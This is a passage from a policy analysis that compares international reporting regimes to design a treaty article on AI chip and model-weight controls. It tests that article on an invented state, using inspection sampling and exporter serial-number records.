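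In June 2024 governments agreed to amend the regulations, partly because poorer countries had complained about this. Under the amendments, states are to maintain or increase their own spending on the regulations as necessary, subject to their laws and available resources, and to work together on stable financing. The amendments also create a Coordinating Financial Mechanism to identify what countries need, match those needs with existing funding and encourage new contributions. A new committee of member states will support implementation but will not punish states.

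The amendments do not set an amount that any state must pay. The mechanism is closer to a better-organised version of the matchmaking under resolution 1540 than to the ozone fund. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for states that had not rejected them. The United States, long one of the largest donors to global health, had rejected them that July. It is too early to know whether poor countries have received more money as a result of the amendments.

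### If a state scored its own chip controls

On a vaguely worded scale, Malaysia could have rated itself level 4 in late 2026 by citing its laws, while an outsider who asked for a list of chip importers might have rated it level 2.

The wording of the levels can prevent some exaggeration. A country can easily be generous in judging whether it "has effective import controls", but it is much harder to exaggerate a claim that it "can name the importer of every advanced server that arrived last quarter", because a visitor can ask to see the names. An outside team could then score a sample of countries on the same questions in the same year, which would measure exaggeration more cleanly than the health scores allow. Health ministries also run simulated outbreaks to test their plans, and test shipments would test a customs service in much the same way.

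Countries would probably have more reason to inflate their scores on chip controls than on health. A country that reports a low health score may attract a donor, and an inflated score mainly harms its own people when an epidemic arrives. With chip controls, a low score could lead to the loss of licences, and the harm from an inflated one would fall mainly on American security.

Mistakes in health also tend to be discovered, because people fall ill, go to hospital and die, and statisticians can count excess deaths even when a government hides them. If 5,000 chips are secretly moved from Johor to a Shanghai data centre, the false score may stand for years. A chip treaty also would not have decades to change officials' habits. In the human rights studies, benefits built up over many rounds of reporting. If each round took four years, a duty that began in 2027 would not reach its third review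 until the late 2030s.

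## The cases compared, with a model reporting article tested on a weak state

Governments that want a reporting duty for AI chips cannot wait decades to see whether it works, so they will have to borrow from existing regimes. The table compares seven, but their filing rates measure different things. The resolution 1540 rate counts every state that has reported at least once since 2004, while the Arms Trade Treaty rate covers a single year.

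| Regime | Legal force | Content | Frequency | Who checks | Penalty for silence | Assistance | Filing rate | Evidence on enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 | Controls binding, reports requested | Laws and measures | Once, then updates | Committee's experts, from documents | None | Voluntary matchmaking | 96% at least once | Little; matrices record penalties but not their use |
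| Arms Trade Treaty | Binding | Arms exports and imports | Yearly | Outside researchers, if reports are public | None | Small voluntary fund | 61% for 2025 | None on refused licences |
| Montreal Protocol | Binding | Chemicals made, traded and destroyed | Yearly | Secretariat and committee; scientists sample the air | Public naming, possible loss of rights | Fund pays for national offices | 86% on time for 2024, 99% eventually | Air samples exposed illegal production, and China prosecuted some offenders |
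| Chemical Weapons Convention | Binding | Chemicals made and traded | Yearly | Inspectors, at declared plants | Possible, but members preferred more time and help | Legal help on request | Unknown; many members have nothing to declare | 67% have full laws; little on their use |
| Financial Action Task Force | No treaty | Laws, statistics and results | At each evaluation, then progress reports if listed | Visiting experts | Lower grades, possible grey-listing | No duty, but plenty of help | Not applicable | Laws improved quickly; average effectiveness 28% in 2023 |
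| Human rights treaties | Binding | Laws, statistics, response to earlier advice | Every two to five years, mostly | Expert committees and campaign groups | None | Some UN training | Women's rights: 97% of first reports, about half of later ones | Fewer abuses after repeated reviews |
| Health regulations | Binding | Self-scores on 35 indicators | Yearly | Visiting experts, if invited | None | "To the extent possible" | Nearly all | Scores mostly failed to predict COVID-19 outcomes |

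### Clear patterns and conflicting cases

A legal duty does not guarantee that governments file reports, and many file without one. Almost every state has sent the one report that resolution 1540 requests, though a single report is much less work than the annual reports that the Arms Trade Treaty requires. About four in ten treaty members have yet to file their report for 2025.

The Arms Trade Treaty and the Montreal Protocol both require yearly reports, so their figures for 2024 are easier to compare. According to Nijs, 44 per cent of the arms reports met the 31 May deadline. A month later, 37 per cent of the ozone reports had arrived. By October, 64 per cent of the arms reports had arrived, compared with 98 per cent of the ozone reports, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Ozone officers caught up before their own deadline of 30 September and the November meeting where countries with missing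 reports are named. The fund's money may therefore matter partly because it keeps somebody in post to answer reminders.

Evidence on enforcement is poor almost everywhere. Most regimes can count new laws, but few collect data on refusals, inspections and prosecutions. False reports tend to be discovered through evidence the reporting government does not control, such as air samples in the CFC-11 case.

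The cases conflict on whether help or pressure works better. Most of the countries that were furthest behind on chemical weapons laws in 2005 still lacked full legislation 20 years later, despite free legal help. Listing by the Financial Action Task Force usually led to a strong law within five years, but listed countries often received advisers too, and listing has achieved little in the weakest states. The human rights committees have no large fund and cannot impose penalties, yet their repeated reviews seem to improve states' conduct.

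Seven cases are too few to isolate the effect of assistance. Even if regimes differed in only six yes-or-no ways, such as whether reports are yearly and whether failing to report has consequences, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the table covers at most seven. The Montreal Protocol is also the only regime in the table that pays for permanent reporting offices across the developing world. It had other advantages, and nobody can work out how much each contributed.

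Comparing one country's reporting across several regimes holds its civil service roughly constant. Malaysia files its ozone and chemical weapons reports, yet it had to ask the United States who was buying its chips. Its officials can evidently file reports when they have the records. This is only one country, but it suggests that a chip treaty should deal with records and legal powers first.

### A model article

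Negotiators could put the following text in an AI treaty or a trade agreement.

1. This article covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and servers containing them ("controlled chips"). It also covers AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations whose developers have not published the weights ("controlled models"). The parties may change these figures by a two-thirds vote, and each change binds every party after 90 days.
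2. Each party shall name one office and at least two contact officials. Its law shall allow that office to demand records from importers, owners and data-centre operators, and to enter their sites.
3. By 30 September each year, each party shall report for the previous year, on the secretariat's form:
   - controlled chips imported, re-exported, destroyed and installed
   - foreign customers renting more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP
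   - licences granted and refused, inspections and their results, seizures, cases opened and closed, and staff numbers
   - for controlled models, the laws and security rules in force, the companies holding the weights, licences and orders issued, and known thefts

A party with nothing to declare shall say so on the form.
4. Each party shall publish its totals. It shall put serial numbers, names of buyers and customers, site addresses and orders to individual companies in a confidential annex. Only the secretariat and the exporting and importing governments concerned may read an entry. A party may withhold a public figure if it marks the omission.
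5. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, each exporting party shall send the secretariat the serial number, buyer and destination of every controlled chip shipped. The secretariat shall pass these records to the importing party within 14 days and ask it to explain any differences from its own report.
6. Exporting parties shall presume approval of chip licences for buyers in a party whose report is up to date, unless they have evidence against a particular buyer. On 31 October the secretariat shall publish the names of parties that have not reported and ask them what they need. A party whose report is a year late loses the presumption until it files. A party shall not lose the presumption because of gaps it discloses.
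7. *Optional.* A fund shall pay for four inspectors and a records officer in any party that asks and has fewer than ten staff doing this work. Exporting parties shall contribute in proportion to their sales of controlled chips.

### Reasons for each choice

The chip threshold comes from Malaysia's 2025 permit rule. It measures computing power, which avoids the confusion caused by Malaysia's later nanometre test. The American rule identifies items by export classification codes, as National Law Review explains, but a treaty that copied those codes would change whenever Washington rewrote them. Changes are adopted by vote, to avoid the deadlock that Russia can cause in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and bind automatically because many countries have been slow to copy additions to the chemical weapons list into national law.

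The threshold for rented computing is the American one. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data-centre owners to track each customer group's computing power across linked sites, so many operators should already have this figure.

The reporting office needs legal powers because some chemical weapons authorities that governments set up in a hurry had none. It needs two contacts because Arms Trade Treaty projects were least likely to last where everything depended on one official. It will also have to collect information from many parts of government. In April 2026, more than 40 people from nearly 20 Costa Rican ministries and institutions met to plan the country's work on resolution 1540, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN disarmament office (UNODA).

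Resolution 1540 also shows why the secretariat should supply a form. The 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting* prescribe no template, and the Committee published its first technical guide to export controls more than 20 years after the resolution. The rule about having nothing to declare would help the secretariat avoid a problem in the chemical weapons regime, where it is hard to tell a country that has no industry to declare from one that never checked.

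The form includes inspection results because the number of inspections alone doesn't show what officers found. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined 676 American end-use checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Officers found 544 buyers in order and signs of violations in 38 cases. They could not complete the other 94 checks, for example because they could not find the business. A form with only "passed" and "failed" would misrepresent these incomplete checks, which were about one in seven of the total.

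A deadline of 30 September suits small ministries, since most ozone reports arrive between June and September. But nine months is a long time in the chip trade, so exporters would report every quarter. Importing countries could use the quarterly figures as they already use refrigerant exporters' data.

Many Arms Trade Treaty members hide their whole reports, and the confidential annex should reduce the temptation to do so. The annex would also give Malaysian data centres a safer way to disclose their clients, with whom they often have confidentiality agreements.

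The hardest part of the article to design is the consequence for failing to report. Case-by-case licence review would not deter Malaysia or Indonesia, because the United States already applies it to them. The article therefore offers easier licences and withdraws them if a state goes a year without reporting. It protects governments that admit gaps, because the Montreal Protocol's mild first response to breaches seems to make members fairly willing to report them. A state could exploit this protection by honestly reporting every year that it enforces nothing. The United States would probably insist on a time limit for fixing disclosed gaps, which would be reasonable if someone paid for the fixes.

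The optional clause funds salaries for as long as the office stays small, whereas grants under the Arms Trade Treaty are short-term. Short courses also reach few people. According to UNODA, India and the UN trained just over 20 officials from nine countries in a four-day course in February 2026, or two or three per country.

### Testing the article on an invented state

The state in this test and its numbers are invented for illustration. It has three licensing officers and 40 data centres with 1,500 controlled chips each, or 60,000 in total. Smugglers have taken 600 of the chips, or 1 per cent. If these were H100s, their combined 9.5 million TPP would be below the American limit on renting to Chinese companies. The research group Epoch AI puts all alleged diversions up to the end of 2025 at the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s, almost 500 times as many as in this example.

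Suppose first that the owners still list the missing chips as present and the officers have a complete register. As with chip recalls, the officers need about 300 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. That number hardly depends on the size of the stock, so a small state has to check a much larger share of its chips than a big one to detect the same percentage loss.

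Three officers would struggle to make 300 checks, because a random sample would take them to almost every site. If each site took two officers two days, including travel, one round would take 160 officer-days, about a quarter of the team's year. They could ask owners to send in the chips instead. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the cost at $200 per inspection, or $60,000 for 300 chips, plus overheads. But Avellar and Grunewald cite a study in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent of their Nvidia chips a year, which would be 270 chips here. Recalling 300 for inspection would more than double the number normally removed in a year.

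The treaty could reduce the number of checks by defining how large a loss matters. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for nuclear material, according to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. It sizes its samples to find at least one defective item if the defective items add up to a "significant quantity". If the treaty's threshold were 758 H100s, the American rental limit, the officers would need 236 checks. If it were 10,000 chips, they would need only 17, but smugglers could take thousands of chips with much less risk of being caught.

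Now suppose that all 600 missing chips came from one data centre. A random sample from the national register works as well as before. But busy officers will prefer to visit a few sites and check many chips at each. If they choose 4 of the 40 sites at random, they have a 10 per cent chance of including the one with the missing chips, even if they check 75 chips at each site, or 300 in total.

A few checks at every site would be better. At the affected data centre 40 per cent of the chips are missing, so six random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Six checks at each of the 40 sites would total 240, fewer than in the original sample, but getting to every site would be difficult.

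### What exporters' records and paid inspectors would change

A more careful smuggler would leave the 600 chips off the declaration. If the register listed only the chips owners declared, every chip on it would be where it should be, and even 3,000 checks instead of 300 would find nothing wrong.

With exporters' serial numbers, the officers would detect this loss without a visit. They would see 60,000 chips on the exporters' list and 59,400 on the owners', and would know from the buyer's name whom to ask about the missing 600. The table gives the approximate chance of detecting the loss if all the missing chips came from one site.

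| Arrangement | Owner still lists the missing chips | Owner leaves them off |
|---|---|---|
| Officers visit 4 sites, no exporters' records | 10% | Near 0% |
| Officers visit 4 sites, with exporters' records | 10% | Near 100% |
| Paid inspectors visit all 40 sites, no exporters' records | 95% | Near 0% |
| Paid inspectors visit all 40 sites, with exporters' records | 95% | Near 100% |

Real records would be messier. If 2 per cent of the serial numbers had typing errors or belonged to late deliveries, the officers would have to sort 1,200 innocent mismatches from the 600 real ones. Checking all 1,800 at half an hour each would occupy all three officers for 40 working days. Buyers' names would help too, because innocent errors should average about 30 per data centre, so a site with 600 mismatches would stand out. If the buyer was a trader who had resold the chips, the officers would have to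 use their power to demand the trader's records.

Exporters' records would also miss chips that smugglers brought in from elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald point out that even without records, an inspector may notice that a building is too small for the number of chips it supposedly holds. A copied serial-number sticker could defeat a visual check, so they suggest having a running chip prove its identity with its built-in secret key.

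Four paid inspectors working in pairs could visit all 40 sites in 40 working days. The United States could not easily do this for the invented state, because it has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. The paper proposes that importers hire private inspectors. It estimates that 70 inspections a month per million chips, costing $2.5 million a year, would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. In proportion, the invented state would need about four inspections a month, costing $150,000 a year. But 25 visits in six months would reach only 63 per cent of its equally sized sites, so that budget looks too low for a small country with many data centres.

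Enforcement can take years after a gap is found. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, American officials opened 290 export cases relating to Russia and Belarus in the period it studied and had closed only seven, because such cases generally take four to five years. The invented state could therefore do everything right and still have no convictions in its first few reports. Readers of those reports would learn more from the number of sites inspected and cases opened. If the minister told prosecutors to leave a large investor alone, paying for more inspectors would not help.

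### Model weights

Suppose the same invented state has one company with a controlled model, defined as in the abandoned American control of January 2025. That control started from a presumption of denial for most of the world and of approval for a short list of allies, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The state may have no such control, and could truthfully report that it has none.

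The state should not report how many copies of a model's weights exist. A company may store the same weights on hundreds of servers and add or delete copies every day. Even if inspectors found all 200 declared copies, they would not know whether somebody had taken another abroad.

Random checks would not detect theft either, because they look for missing items, and copying weights leaves the originals in place. Exporters' records would cover only lawful transfers. A file fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents, could serve as a serial number for lawfully transferred weights, but changing a single weight would produce a different code.

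The government can report its security rules, which companies they cover, and the thefts those companies have disclosed. A report of no thefts means little unless companies must disclose thefts and can detect them. Outside testers could try to copy a harmless file about the size of a model out of a company's systems, and the state could report how many attempts the company caught. Catching ten out of ten would be encouraging, but a company that misses a quarter of all attempts would still catch all ten about 6 per cent of the time.

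Three licensing officers would probably lack the skills for such tests, and the four inspectors in the optional clause would mainly be trained to find hardware. The fund would have to pay for security specialists instead, perhaps a small team shared by several countries. Many weak states will have no company that develops such models, though a foreign company may store its model weights in their data centres. In that case the developer's home government is better placed to report on security, and the host could simply confirm which site holds the weights.
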